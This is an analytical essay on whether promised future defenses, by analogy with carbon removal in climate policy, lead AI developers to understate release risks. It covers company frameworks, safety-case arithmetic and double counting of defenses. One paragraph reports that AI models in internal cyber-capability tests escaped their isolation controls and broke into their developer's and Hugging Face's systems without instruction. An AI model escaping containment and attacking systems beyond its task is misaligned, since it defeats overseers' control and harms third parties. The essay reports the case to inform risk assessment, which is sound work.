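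Sign-ups also fell when the advertisement told people not to let removal distract them from cutting emissions, so the drop may not be evidence of deterrence. Perhaps people found the subject less appealing. Merk and Wagner had expected that, if removal weakened the desire for cuts, the advertisement presenting it as a substitute would attract more people than the one about cutting emissions, but it attracted fewer. In a parallel campaign that counted likes, the differences were mostly smaller and did not follow the same pattern. Signing up for a charity's newsletter is also a much smaller action than supporting a carbon tax or closing a power station.

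In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) used a more careful design, but they tested solar geoengineering rather than removal. They recruited a representative American sample and kept 2,284 people after attention and comprehension checks. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary emission cuts and a third about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to make the study's purpose less obvious. Participants could then donate their earnings from the experiment to climate charities, follow links to climate petitions, and say whether they supported a carbon tax and intended to reduce their own emissions.

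Reading about solar geoengineering made no detectable difference. That result alone could mean only that the study was too small to detect an effect. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect large enough to matter, and these gave evidence against one.

That is good evidence about solar geoengineering, but people could respond differently to carbon removal. Merk and Wagner mention an earlier experiment in which information about solar geoengineering increased people's efforts to cut emissions, possibly because the technology frightened them. Planting trees or filtering carbon dioxide from the air probably sounds less alarming, so it may be more likely to reassure people. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe the experimental results for removal as similarly mixed.

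These experiments provide little evidence that a short, balanced description of removal makes the public much less willing to support emission cuts. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of advertising, or about people whose jobs and investments depend on fossil fuels.

### What companies did after pledging net zero

Companies make large decisions about emissions, and researchers can follow the results over several years. In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) study what happened after companies pledged to reach net zero, usually by 2050. In their sample of 1,972 large companies, the number with a pledge rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024.

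Simply comparing companies with and without pledges would be misleading, because companies that already managed climate issues well were more likely to make one. Dietz and Hastreiter therefore matched companies that were similar in size, emissions, climate management, region and sector. This gave them 906 companies, which they compared using a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in emissions at companies that pledged − change at similar companies that had not yet pledged

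If emissions fell by 6% at the companies that pledged and by 4% at the others, for example, the estimated effect of the pledges would be an extra cut of two percentage points. The method works only if emissions in the two groups would have changed similarly without the pledges. They did change similarly before the pledges, which makes the assumption more believable.

Dietz and Hastreiter found no large or immediate emissions cuts after companies made pledges. Their estimates generally pointed toward lower emissions, especially two to three years later, but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Companies improved some of the more demanding kinds of climate planning, often starting shortly before the pledge. The main emissions data end in 2023, so many companies had only a few years to act.

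If distant pledges had made companies complacent enough to let their emissions rise, the estimates should have been in the opposite direction. But this is only weak evidence against mitigation deterrence, because the study tests the effect of making a pledge, not of relying on removal to meet it. Suppose one steelmaker plans to reach net zero by cutting its emissions by 95%, and another plans to cut 60% and pay for removal to cover the rest. Dietz and Hastreiter count both as having pledged. A direct test of deterrence would compare the two steelmakers.

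The slow start also has more than one explanation. Some companies may have made pledges mainly to improve their image. Others may be waiting for cheaper technology or clearer government policy before they invest, which can be a sensible business decision. But Dietz and Hastreiter note that waiting makes the climate worse even if the company reaches the same end point.

### Why researchers disagree about the evidence

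Readers could conclude from the experiments that deterrence is a minor worry, and from the case studies that it is widespread. Carton and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to what researchers look for. Some treat deterrence as a change in individual attitudes or behavior, which they can test with a survey or an experiment. Others look for changes in institutions and interests, such as weaker regulation or a new argument for keeping an industry going.

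A promise of removal can affect what institutions do without changing public opinion. A minister may include 10 million tonnes of removal in a climate plan because officials need the total to add up, and voters may never hear about it. A survey of voters would then find no deterrence, even if the plan allowed a power station to stay open.

Carton and colleagues favor the broader approach and argue that researchers should accept more kinds of evidence. They are right that experiments on the public miss a great deal. But under the broader approach, a researcher who expects to find the influence of powerful interests can interpret many outcomes as deterrence. Such a researcher could read a government's mention of removal as a delaying tactic and its warning against relying on removal as an empty gesture. A useful theory has to include a prediction of what a government would do if deterrence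 were not happening.

The case-study evidence is also less independent than the number of publications suggests. The four people who wrote the 2023 review also helped write the special issue's introduction, and one of them, Hougaard, wrote the Danish biochar study. This doesn't make their findings wrong, but it would help if researchers who doubted the theory examined similar cases.

Some supporters of removal accept part of the concern. Carbon Gap (2023), an organization that promotes removal, warns that presenting it as a "silver bullet" could create complacency and justify inaction. It also says this indirect effect is hard to quantify.

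The studies with the best comparisons have mostly examined small actions by members of the public, who don't write climate plans. Studies of governments and industries are closer to the decisions that matter but lack a good comparison. A study that combined these strengths would help more than further research of either kind. It could, for example, follow similar governments or companies that were allowed to count different amounts of removal.

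### How strong a claim the evidence supports

Governments and companies have used expected removal to justify emissions they might otherwise have been under more pressure to cut. This probably contributed to delay in some places, because an accepted excuse makes it easier to put off expensive cuts. But these studies don't establish how many extra tonnes were emitted as a result, and the amount could be small compared with the emissions caused by cheap fossil fuels and political opposition to climate policy. Estimates of how much warming could follow if removal falls short, such as McLaren's, don't measure how much delay has already happened.

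A cautious conclusion is that promises of removal have probably helped some governments and companies delay emission cuts, by an unknown amount. Saying that these promises caused the delay is too strong. It is also wrong to say that there is no evidence of mitigation deterrence, unless "evidence" means only a measured change in public attitudes.

### Which evidence matters for AI releases

The decision to release an AI model usually belongs to a few people at one company, sometimes with a regulator involved. That decision depends little on whether the average Facebook user becomes complacent after reading about future defenses. Merk and Wagner suggest that, in climate policy, any deterrent effect may depend more on policymakers' perceptions and on vested and institutional interests.

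The experimental evidence about decision-makers is limited and mixed. Merk and Wagner cite a 2019 survey in which members of the public showed moral hazard but experts on climate engineering did not. This is mildly reassuring because AI companies employ many experts, although the climate experts were not waiting to release a product. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a game by Andrews, Delton and Kline in which players acting as citizens did not reduce their efforts when geoengineering was available, but players acting as policymakers expected them to, at least to some extent. A regulator might similarly misjudge how companies will respond to a promised defense.

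The studies of industry are more relevant because AI companies, like oil companies, can profit from an argument that lets them continue what they are doing. The study of corporate pledges covers companies but does not isolate the effect of a promised technology. The European accounting rules may be the closest match. Under them, a formal credit can permit more of a harmful activity even if no one acts in bad faith. A company that subtracts promised defenses from its estimate of risk uses a similar procedure.

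For the same reason, climate models may resemble a strict release test more than they resemble a government. A government can ignore a climate model's cheapest plan, but a company that has committed to releasing any AI model below a fixed risk threshold will release more models whenever it gives promised defenses more credit. In practice, executives can overrule the test or change the threshold, so the comparison is imperfect.

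Deterrence is in one respect easier to detect in AI than in climate policy, where researchers have to guess what a government would have done without the promise of removal. If an AI company writes down its risk estimate, its threshold and the credit it gives to each defense, an outsider can set the credit for promised defenses to zero and check whether the release would still have passed the company's own test.

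## Finding promised defenses in a release argument

An outsider must find the promised defenses in a release argument before giving them zero credit, and release arguments rarely list them. A developer may use much the same words, in the same paragraph, for a screening system that already blocks dangerous orders and for one that a government hopes to fund, and a reader who isn't watching for the difference will credit both.

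### Five stages of readiness

Laboratories can buy made-to-order DNA from specialist suppliers. A supplier that checks each order for dangerous sequences can refuse to help someone build a pathogen. If a developer cites DNA screening as a reason to release a model with strong biology skills, the screening could be at any of five stages:

| Stage | What it would mean for DNA screening | What to ask for |
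|---|---|---|
| Working and tested | Nearly all suppliers screen, and testers who tried to slip dangerous orders past them mostly failed | The test results, and whether the testers had help from a comparable model |
| Deployed but untested | Suppliers screen, but nobody has seriously tried to get past them | The share of suppliers that screen, and a date for a test |
| Funded with a date | A government has paid for a screening system that should open in 2028 | The contract and progress against the schedule |
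| Announced | A minister has said that screening will become compulsory | Who is responsible, and whether they have any money |
| Merely expected | Someone thinks suppliers will start screening once the danger is obvious | The reasons for thinking so |

The bottom three rows of the table are promised defenses. A deployed but untested defense is harder to classify, because it may already be stopping most attacks or almost none. Similarly, the direct air capture plant Orca was running but captured far less carbon dioxide than analysts had assumed.

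The stages describe how much of a defense exists, not how likely it is to arrive. Office workers will probably become more suspicious of strange emails without anyone funding it, while a government computer system with a budget and a deadline may never work. But a developer who relies on workers becoming more suspicious should still say that this hasn't happened yet.

A defense can also be at different stages in different organizations. A large bank may have installed and tested a software patch that a small hospital hasn't heard of. "A patch is available" is true for both, but only the bank is safer. This is especially important for open weights, because attackers can use them against the hospital as easily as against the bank.

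### Wording that hides the stage

"Society will adapt" may well be true, but it leaves out who will adapt, what they will do and when they will finish. A reader can test such a claim by adding those details: "By March, the ten largest DNA suppliers will screen every order, and an outside laboratory will have tried to get past them." If the developer can't supply them, the defense is merely expected, however confident the claim sounded.

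The phrase "defenders will benefit" does not distinguish between having a tool and being protected. A hospital's security team benefits as soon as it gets a model that can find flaws in the hospital's software. But the hospital becomes safer only when the team fixes those flaws, and many hospitals have no security team.

Promised defenses can be harder to notice in the present tense than in the future tense. "Governments are strengthening biosecurity" could describe a national network of laboratories or a bill that nobody has voted on. Words such as "can", "potential" and "viable" mean that a defense is possible, not that anyone has built it. The word "resilience", meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm, can make several defenses sound like one thing that society already has.

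A release argument may also rely on a promised defense without mentioning it. This happens when a developer estimates the damage from a successful attack by assuming better hospitals than those that exist.

### How an outside defense changes the risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows where such an assumption would enter. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough to use. The paper's example is for an imaginary AI assistant that a developer hosts. Testers try to get around the assistant's safeguards, and the time they need is one input to an estimate of how much the assistant increases the risk of misuse.

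Clymer and colleagues leave society's defenses outside the scope of their safety case. They also leave out the argument that open-weight models offset their own danger by making society more resilient. But they explain how outside defenses would change the estimate. In simplified form, the calculation is:

annual risk = a × p × D

added risk = annual risk with the assistant − annual risk without it

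Here a is the number of attempts a year, p is the average chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the expected damage from a success. The full version derives p from how long attackers are willing to spend and how much their chances improve with more time. Safeguards lower p by making attackers spend longer getting the assistant's help. Outside defenses can lower D, or lower p whether or not the attacker uses AI.

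Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, a success does 100 units of damage, and the assistant raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%. Annual risk rises from 10 units to 20, so the assistant adds 10. If better medical care halves the damage from a success, the assistant adds only 5. A developer that tolerates up to 6 units of added risk a year would then release it. Someone who sees only "D = 50" for the damage from a success can't tell whether the figure reflects today's hospitals or the ones a government plans to have in 2030, so the developer should also publish the added risk with today's hospitals.

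Under this formula, a working defense can count against a release. Suppose new DNA screening stops half of the attackers who would have succeeded without AI, but the assistant helps attackers avoid the screening. The chance of success without the assistant falls to 0.5%, while the chance with it stays at 2%. The assistant now adds 15 units of risk instead of 10, although nobody is less safe than before the screening began. It therefore helps to look at the total risk as well as the added risk.

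The period the estimate covers also matters. The imaginary developer forecasts risk one month ahead and promises to correct any dangerous rise within a month, if necessary by restricting access. In one illustrative simulation, the risk passes the threshold three months after someone finds a way around all the safeguards, which leaves the developer time to act. A defense due in two years can't reduce the damage from an attack next month, so it shouldn't be counted in this forecast.

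An open-weight developer can't restrict access after release, so it has to estimate risk over several years. A promised defense could reasonably lower the estimate for the later years, but only if the developer gives a separate figure for each year. A single average that included protection in 2029 would hide a lack of protection in 2027.

Clymer and colleagues set a high standard of evidence for the developer's own safeguards. They say the testers should be more skilled than the novice attackers they stand in for, be paid large sums for getting through, and own no shares in the company. An outside defense that lowers the same estimate deserves a comparable test. Even then the result would be rough, since Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

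### Outside defenses in guidance for developers

In the open-weight framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues give outside defenses a much larger role by weighing the danger of a release against society's resilience. Their examples include teaching people to recognize misinformation, using AI to detect cyberattacks and requiring DNA suppliers to check orders. Each of these could be further along in some countries than in others.

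Their focus on resilience at the time of release should rule out credit for future defenses, but they recommend one overall judgment instead of a separate test for each factor. Two reviewers could agree about the model and disagree about resilience, and a reader who saw only the reviewers' conclusions wouldn't know why they differed. A reviewer could also count a promised defense in the overall judgment without mentioning it.

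Tse and colleagues also argue that open release can itself strengthen resilience, because defenders can adapt the model and run it on their own computers. They add that the overall risk falls only if defenses spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers. Nobody can have observed whether this will happen when the developer decides to release the model, so any resilience the release is supposed to create is only expected at that point, even if the reasons for expecting it are good.

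They acknowledge that if a released model later turns out to be too dangerous, the response has to come from the wider world. Overestimating society's defenses therefore does the most harm when those defenses are the only protection left.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists "supporting ecosystem mitigations" among five common ways to reduce risk. This means helping others build defenses, for example by sharing information about threats or supporting DNA screening, disease monitoring and tools that find software flaws. The Forum accepts that developers will often not be the main builders of these defenses.

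A company may finish helping with a defense before the defense works. A company that gives $5 million to a wastewater monitoring project has done its part, but the project still has to buy equipment, hire staff and show that it can detect an outbreak. The Forum lists this kind of support beside content filters that developers already run, so a reader could easily give both the same weight. Its suggestions for testing, which include paying outsiders to break safeguards, suit the filters much better and would reveal little about whether a city would notice a new disease.

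*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also gives resilience more prominence. It makes resilience a fourth main area of research because efforts to prevent harm have proved insufficient, partly because misuse of open-weight models is hard to prevent. A developer could cite the document as evidence that resilience is important, but not as evidence that society is already resilient, since research priorities are usually unsolved problems.

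### What the companies' own frameworks count

The largest AI developers publish frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities. The central release rules of Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not credit future outside defenses, though Google DeepMind does credit them when it decides how well to protect its models from theft.

Meta's wording is the strictest. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, if a model would substantially contribute to a catastrophic attack, Meta deploys it when safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated". Meta's estimate of the remaining risk counts mitigations that "have been implemented". This wording would exclude a defense that has only been funded.

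The rule matters more now that Meta is returning to open weights. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta will give an independent board the power to approve its safety criteria for releases and to review whether releases meet them. The board could apply the rule to anything Meta assumes about defenses outside the company.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". The phrase doesn't specify what may contribute to that result, so readers have to use the evidence for a particular release to determine whether outside defenses played a part. They also need to know which version of the framework applied. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was preparing a new one, according to eWeek's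 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing regular risk reports. Each report lists the mitigations in place on a particular date and assesses the remaining risk. A report may also describe measures that Anthropic plans "to implement shortly". These are promises too, although they concern the company's own safeguards. Anthropic commits to carrying them out or reporting noteworthy changes, which at least gives outsiders a way to check.

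One item in the policy comes closer to a promised outside defense. For models that could help a well-funded team create new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to write policy recommendations for early detection and response and share them with policymakers. The policy lists this plan under mitigations, beside safeguards that already operate, but the detection system itself counts only as "expected" on the readiness scale until a government at least announces it. Anthropic doesn't state that the recommendations lower its estimate of the risk.

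Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the clearest case of credit for defenses that don't yet exist. For each dangerous capability, the company recommends a level of security to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights. It accepts that powerful states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but argues that stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation because of "the potential for automated cyber-defense and social adaptation". For models that could manipulate people on a large scale, it cites "the viability of social defenses".

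The words "potential" and "viability" indicate that these defenses are only expected. The reasoning follows the pattern of mitigation deterrence because it treats the prospect of a later defense as a reason against a protection that the company could strengthen now. A stolen model is also much like an open-weight release, because the company can't get it back.

For biological and similar weapons, by contrast, Google DeepMind treats the difficulty of building defenses as a reason to protect the weights. It still recommends the same level of security for all three capabilities. In the biological case, it argues that the attackers who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be good at stealing it. So the expected defenses don't make the recommended security level lower for cyber models than for biological ones, but they do help the company argue against a higher level for cyber models.

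This approach is reasonable in some respects. Strong security is expensive and slows research, and the company describes its recommended levels as minimums that it may often exceed. Outsiders can't tell from the framework whether the company's models are less secure because of this argument.

Google DeepMind's list of factors for judging a release includes the strength of the safeguards, the size of the deployment, what other public models can do, how often similar misuse has happened and the likely consequences of misuse. The list doesn't name outside defenses, but an estimate of the consequences of misuse could include an unstated assumption about future hospitals or software.

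These frameworks also make it difficult to remove the credit and recalculate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies usually don't set explicit numerical risk thresholds, and outside checks on whether they follow their frameworks remain limited. When there is no such threshold, an outsider can only ask the developer whether it would have made the same decision without the promised defense.

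### The case for relying on resilience

Some critics of restrictions on AI argue that society should put more effort into resilience. The policy researcher Helen Toner starts her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* from the observation that building the most capable model gets more expensive each year, while matching a given level of capability rapidly gets cheaper. A task that first needs one of the world's largest computing clusters can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

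A government that wants to keep one dangerous capability from spreading would therefore have to control more and more people and computers. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year, until anyone with enough soil came under suspicion. She thinks such a policy would eventually be invasive and ineffective.

Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an adaptation buffer. She proposes that governments and companies use it to prepare, starting as soon as people can see what attackers will be able to do. They could stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses and help power companies improve their security. Toner says she isn't an expert in these fields and offers the measures only as examples.

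To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that developers delay the wide release of a new capability and that researchers forecast it earlier so that preparation starts sooner. But she warns that the buffer may still be too short, especially if several threats arrive together or a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Suppose researchers can clearly foresee a capability in January 2027 and open-weight models will have it by January 2029. Defenders then have 24 months, which is enough time to build a defense that takes 20. But if a developer releases open weights with that capability in January 2028, defenders have only 12 months, and attackers get the model eight months before the defense is ready. The developer can't use the adaptation buffer to justify that release, because the release ends the buffer.

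In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restricting access is brittle because it depends on one chokepoint. Nuclear controls can focus on enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent material, and its main techniques are widely known. If one technical advance made powerful models much cheaper to train, the restrictions could fail at once. A society that had relied on them and neglected other defenses would be badly exposed.

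Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence comes mainly from computer security. When malicious programs began to spread over the internet, companies responded with better browsers, faster patches and rewards for people who reported flaws. Tools that automatically search for software flaws were freely available to attackers, but defenders adopted them too and had better access to the systems they were testing. For biological attacks, they point out that an attacker still needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill. Governments can add obstacles to acquiring each of these without restricting AI.

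This history supports the view that defenses can work even when a dangerous tool is widely available, but it is less reassuring about how soon they will work. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers had a large advantage for a while and that teenagers could bring down major websites. They also concentrate on defenses that eventually succeeded, while McLaren and Markusson's history has the opposite problem of concentrating on climate technologies that disappointed. Most damage to computers is also easier to repair than the damage from a pandemic.

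Kapoor and Narayanan say that work on resilience is "not automatic", and they describe the US government's record on it as underwhelming because the work requires many agencies to cooperate and lawmakers to provide money. That is a good reason to be cautious about a defense that a government has only announced.

Their essay does support the kind of argument, needing no promised defense, that Thinking Machines made for Inkling. If attackers will get an equivalent model from someone else in three months, withholding this one prevents at most three months of additional harm.

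A release argument goes wrong when "restrictions won't last, so we should build defenses" becomes "we are building defenses, so we don't need restrictions". This turns a reason to work faster into an assumption that the work is finished. Toner clearly doesn't accept the second argument, since she values the current delay between the most advanced private models and their open equivalents. Kapoor and Narayanan are more doubtful about restrictions, but they too think testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

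### Early access for defenders and the withheld cryptography methods

In 2026, AI companies gave some defenders early access to models that are good at finding software flaws, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies often lack the staff to defend themselves. Early access can still be valuable, because defenders may not be able to find some of the flaws without the model.

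Access is only the first step in the defense, as Commey's timing condition made clear. Someone then has to use the model to find a flaw, the software's maker has to write a patch, and the people who run the software have to install it. A developer who reports that "defenders have had the model for three months" is saying only how long they have had to work. The developer would tell readers much more by reporting that software makers have fixed 80% of the serious flaws and that half of the affected hospitals have installed the patches.

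The staged release of GLM-5.3 shows why the condition for moving to the next stage matters. According to Tse and colleagues, its developer published the weights once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. The developer could have met those conditions without any hospital becoming safer, so giving security partners early access would not by itself justify credit for a working defense.

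Anthropic and OpenAI handled a different discovery more cautiously. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

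The new standards exist, but their protection depends on who has adopted them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, so their defense is scheduled but incomplete. A bank that has already switched may be protected now, while one that hasn't started can only expect to be protected later. The companies' date is not evidence of when any bank will be ready.

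The two companies kept the methods secret while organizations move to the new standards, although they could have argued that a replacement was available and published everything. If the move takes longer than planned, they can keep the methods secret for longer. A developer that had published because of the 2027 date would have no similar way to respond to a delay.

Secrecy has limits too. Attackers can learn from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find, and the two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third group may do the same. Organizations that still use the older cryptography don't know how long they have to replace it.

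## Three ways a promised defense can leave more risk than no promise

A promised defense that never arrives does harm when people act differently because of the promise. But if a developer would have withheld its model anyway, and a government then fails to build the screening system it announced, nobody is less safe than before the announcement.

McLaren, whose history of climate targets supplied much of the record of failed promises, has estimated how large this damage could be for carbon removal between 2020 and 2100. The estimate covers three types of deterrence: substitution and failure, rebounds, and imagined offsets. McLaren counts tonnes of carbon, each of which makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world currently emits about 12 billion tonnes of carbon a year.

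### Substitution and failure

Here a plan relies on removal in place of some emission cuts, and the removal falls short. Both must happen for the promise to leave more emissions than no promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and would cut 60 million without the promise of removal. It now expects to remove 20 million. If it still cuts 60 million and the removal fails completely, it emits 40 million, the same as without the promise. If it cuts only 40 million because of the promise and the removal fails completely, it emits 60 million.

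Ignoring timing, the general rule is:

extra emissions = expected removal × (share that replaced cuts − share delivered)

If all 20 million tonnes of promised removal replaced cuts and only a quarter is delivered, the country's net emissions are 15 million tonnes higher than they would have been without the promise. If the share delivered is larger than the share that replaced cuts, net emissions are lower than without the promise, even if some of the removal never arrives.

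McLaren's estimate assumes that no carbon removal happens. The 1.5 °C scenarios with little or no overshoot that the IPCC summarized in 2018 removed 71 to 281 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100. McLaren assumed that 70% of this removal, or 50 to 197 billion tonnes, replaced emission cuts. A later modelling study that included direct air capture projected more removal, and using its figures raises the top of the range from 197 to 229 billion tonnes.

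The 70% is a middle value from two comparisons. One compared the IPCC's median removal with the smaller amount needed in scenarios with extremely ambitious emission cuts. The other used studies that ran the same model with and without removal. McLaren also tried 35% for scenarios with little removal and 84% for those with a lot, which widens the range to 25 to 235 billion tonnes. All these percentages come from models, so they don't show how much governments have actually substituted.

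Carbon removal could fail completely for the rest of the century, though this may seem unlikely. McLaren points to fusion power, which has been forecast for decades and is still decades away. Removal can also fail after a promising start, for example if a forest burns down years after its owner sold the carbon credits.

McLaren (2020), in *Carbon Removal*, gives an example of substitution from British farming. The National Farmers' Union's net-zero plan relied on extra carbon stored in soils to offset continuing methane emissions from livestock. If the soils store less than farmers hope, the methane will still have warmed the planet.

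An AI developer can make the same exchange with a safeguard. Suppose its filters on biology questions prevent 8 units of expected harm, and it removes them because it expects DNA screening to prevent 10. The exchange reduces expected harm by 2 units if the screening works fully, but increases it by 5 if the screening prevents only 3. If the developer had kept the filters, even a screening system that prevented nothing would not have increased the risk.

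DNA screening could well fall short. A simple system compares each order with a list of known dangerous sequences. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that this approach will probably miss future threats created with AI. Better systems would also check who is ordering and detect when someone splits a dangerous order into harmless-looking pieces. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* says the world is "not on track to do any of this effectively enough" before high-risk models are widely available.

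If the screening is late, the developer of a hosted model can turn the filters back on. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that the developer can no longer enforce such safeguards once a model's weights are open.

The sign of substitution is a developer dropping a safeguard and citing a defense that doesn't yet work. The largest developers' published frameworks contain no clear example so far, though a company could make such a decision privately. Google DeepMind comes closest, but it cites future cyber-defense to argue against adding protection, not to remove any. McLaren's definition would still count that as substitution if it led to weaker protection, because the definition includes policymakers who fail to tighten a target.

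A dropped safeguard does not by itself show that a promised defense was substituted for it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that Anthropic removed the cyberattack category from its safety policy in February 2026. The previous version had described the danger without setting a threshold. They don't connect the removal to any promised defense, so it is not evidence of substitution.

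### Rebounds

A rebound occurs when the effort to remove carbon causes new emissions. This can happen even if the removal works, and the new emissions can exceed the amount removed. McLaren estimates these emissions at 25 to 134 billion tonnes of carbon, from oil production and changes in land use.

Oil companies can inject captured carbon dioxide into an aging field to push out oil that would otherwise stay underground. By McLaren's figures, this stores about 300 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each extra barrel, but the barrel leads to roughly 430 to 570 kilograms of emissions. The higher figure includes more of the emissions from producing the oil. McLaren puts the total at 25 to 79 billion tonnes of carbon. The real effect is smaller to the extent that the extra oil replaces oil from other fields.

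BECCS can cause a rebound through farming. If energy crops take over farmland, farmers may clear forests elsewhere to grow food. McLaren assumes that this clearing releases carbon equal to 10% to 20% of what BECCS removes, or up to 55 billion tonnes. Estimates of this effect for bioenergy range from 5% to over 100%, and at 100% the clearing cancels the whole benefit.

In AI, a rebound would occur if a program to build defenses spread the dangerous knowledge or tools it was meant to protect against. Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need to work with capable models, but that "every expansion of access also expands who can misuse them". The company proposes to vet defenders and widen access in stages. Even so, a defense deserves credit only for its net effect. If a program prevents 5 units of harm and its wider access adds 2, a developer that subtracts 5 from its risk estimate understates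 the risk by 2.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a program that offers vetted organizations around the world access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's model for life sciences research. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is building DNA screening that examines what a sequence would do, even if nobody has seen that sequence before. This could fix the main weakness of list-based screening. Widening access for the sake of defense is a sign of a possible rebound, but OpenAI has reported no resulting harm.

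How much risk such a program adds depends heavily on the vetting, which can be much weaker than "vetted access" suggests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure outside biodefense. For 11 months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover the platforms on which contractors gave feedback on its models. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, but Anthropic conceded in its own report that many vendors could not have screened out even less capable attackers.

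In a related case, protective work did cause harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which the company reduced its models' safeguards to measure how dangerous they could be in cyberattacks. The models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The case makes it hard to dismiss the idea that defensive work can backfire, though it differs from the rebound in a release argument because the models acted on their own and OpenAI was testing them, not building a defense for others.

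### Imagined offsets

An imagined offset occurs when someone delays an emission cut in the hope that future carbon removal will make up for it, although nobody has planned removal to match. McLaren gives the example of volunteers who plant trees expected to absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organizers, the landowner and a company that buys the carbon credits might each feel entitled to emit another 100 tonnes. If all four did, they would emit 400 tonnes, and the trees would absorb only 100.

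Each of them may be acting reasonably, given what they know, and so may whole industries. When McLaren wrote about the problem in March 2020, airlines were using tree planting to justify more flights, and Shell was selling motorists offsets from trees in Africa. BP's plan for net zero seemed implausible without a lot of carbon removal. These companies were all relying on a limited supply of land and removal, though this doesn't prove that anyone counted the same tonne twice.

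To estimate the possible size of the effect, McLaren looked at emission cuts that would cost more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Supporters of removal often say it could cost less than that, so these are the cuts that people would be most tempted to postpone. In a middling scenario for future emissions, they amount to 543 billion tonnes of carbon, about half of all the cuts. McLaren then subtracted the 80 to 176 billion tonnes that the carbon budget still allowed and the 71 to 281 billion that models already expected removal to handle:

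543 − 80 − 281 = 182

543 − 176 − 71 = 296

McLaren reports 182 to 297 billion tonnes, and the small difference is presumably due to rounding. This is the largest of the three estimates and probably the least certain. It treats all of these expensive cuts as at risk, although McLaren expects some countries and industries to be less tempted than others. The figure is better read as the amount people might postpone than as a prediction.

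### The combined estimate

McLaren's combined range is 371 to 545 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 31 to 45 years of emissions at the current rate. The three low figures add up to much less than 371, and the three high figures to much more than 545. This is because the more removal a plan includes, the fewer expensive cuts remain for people to postpone. The high estimate for substitution therefore goes with the low estimate for imagined offsets:

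| Billion tonnes of carbon | Plans include little removal | Plans include a lot of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | 50 | 229 |
| Rebounds | 25 | 134 |
| Imagined offsets | 297 | 182 |
| Total, after rounding | 371 | 545 |

In the second column, the 229 comes from the study with direct air capture and the 182 from the IPCC's figures. Using the IPCC's figures throughout lowers the total to 513.

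At a middle estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon, the combined range corresponds to an extra 0.6 to 0.9 °C of warming. The often-quoted figure of 1.4 °C requires both the largest amount of carbon and the strongest response that McLaren considered. In that case, a plan to limit warming to 1.5 °C would lead to 2.9 °C.

McLaren calls this total a plausible worst case, not a forecast. It combines a complete failure of removal with rebounds that occur only if companies build a lot of removal capacity, so the industry would have to grow and then fail. McLaren also leaves out ways removal might encourage emission cuts, such as by making an ambitious target seem achievable. The worst case is worth studying because if removal fails decades later, nobody can go back and make the missing cuts.

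None of these numbers applies to AI, but the mistake behind imagined offsets is easy to reproduce with invented units.

### Five developers and one defense

Suppose five developers each release a model that adds 20 units of risk. A government is planning a defense that can absorb 20 units in total. Each developer subtracts the whole defense from its own estimate and reports that its model adds no risk:

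total in the five reports = 5 × (20 − 20) = 0

actual risk if the defense arrives = (5 × 20) − 20 = 80

actual risk if it never arrives = 5 × 20 = 100

This can happen even if every developer is honest. Each calculation would be correct if the other four didn't exist, and a reviewer who saw only one report might find nothing wrong with it.

Allowing for the chance that the defense won't arrive does not prevent double counting. If everyone agrees that the chance is 50%, each developer might claim only 10 units, and the five reports would add up to 50. The true expected risk is 90, because the defense will absorb an average of 10 units for all five models together. To make the reports add up correctly, the developers have to divide those 10 units among themselves, for example by claiming 2 each.

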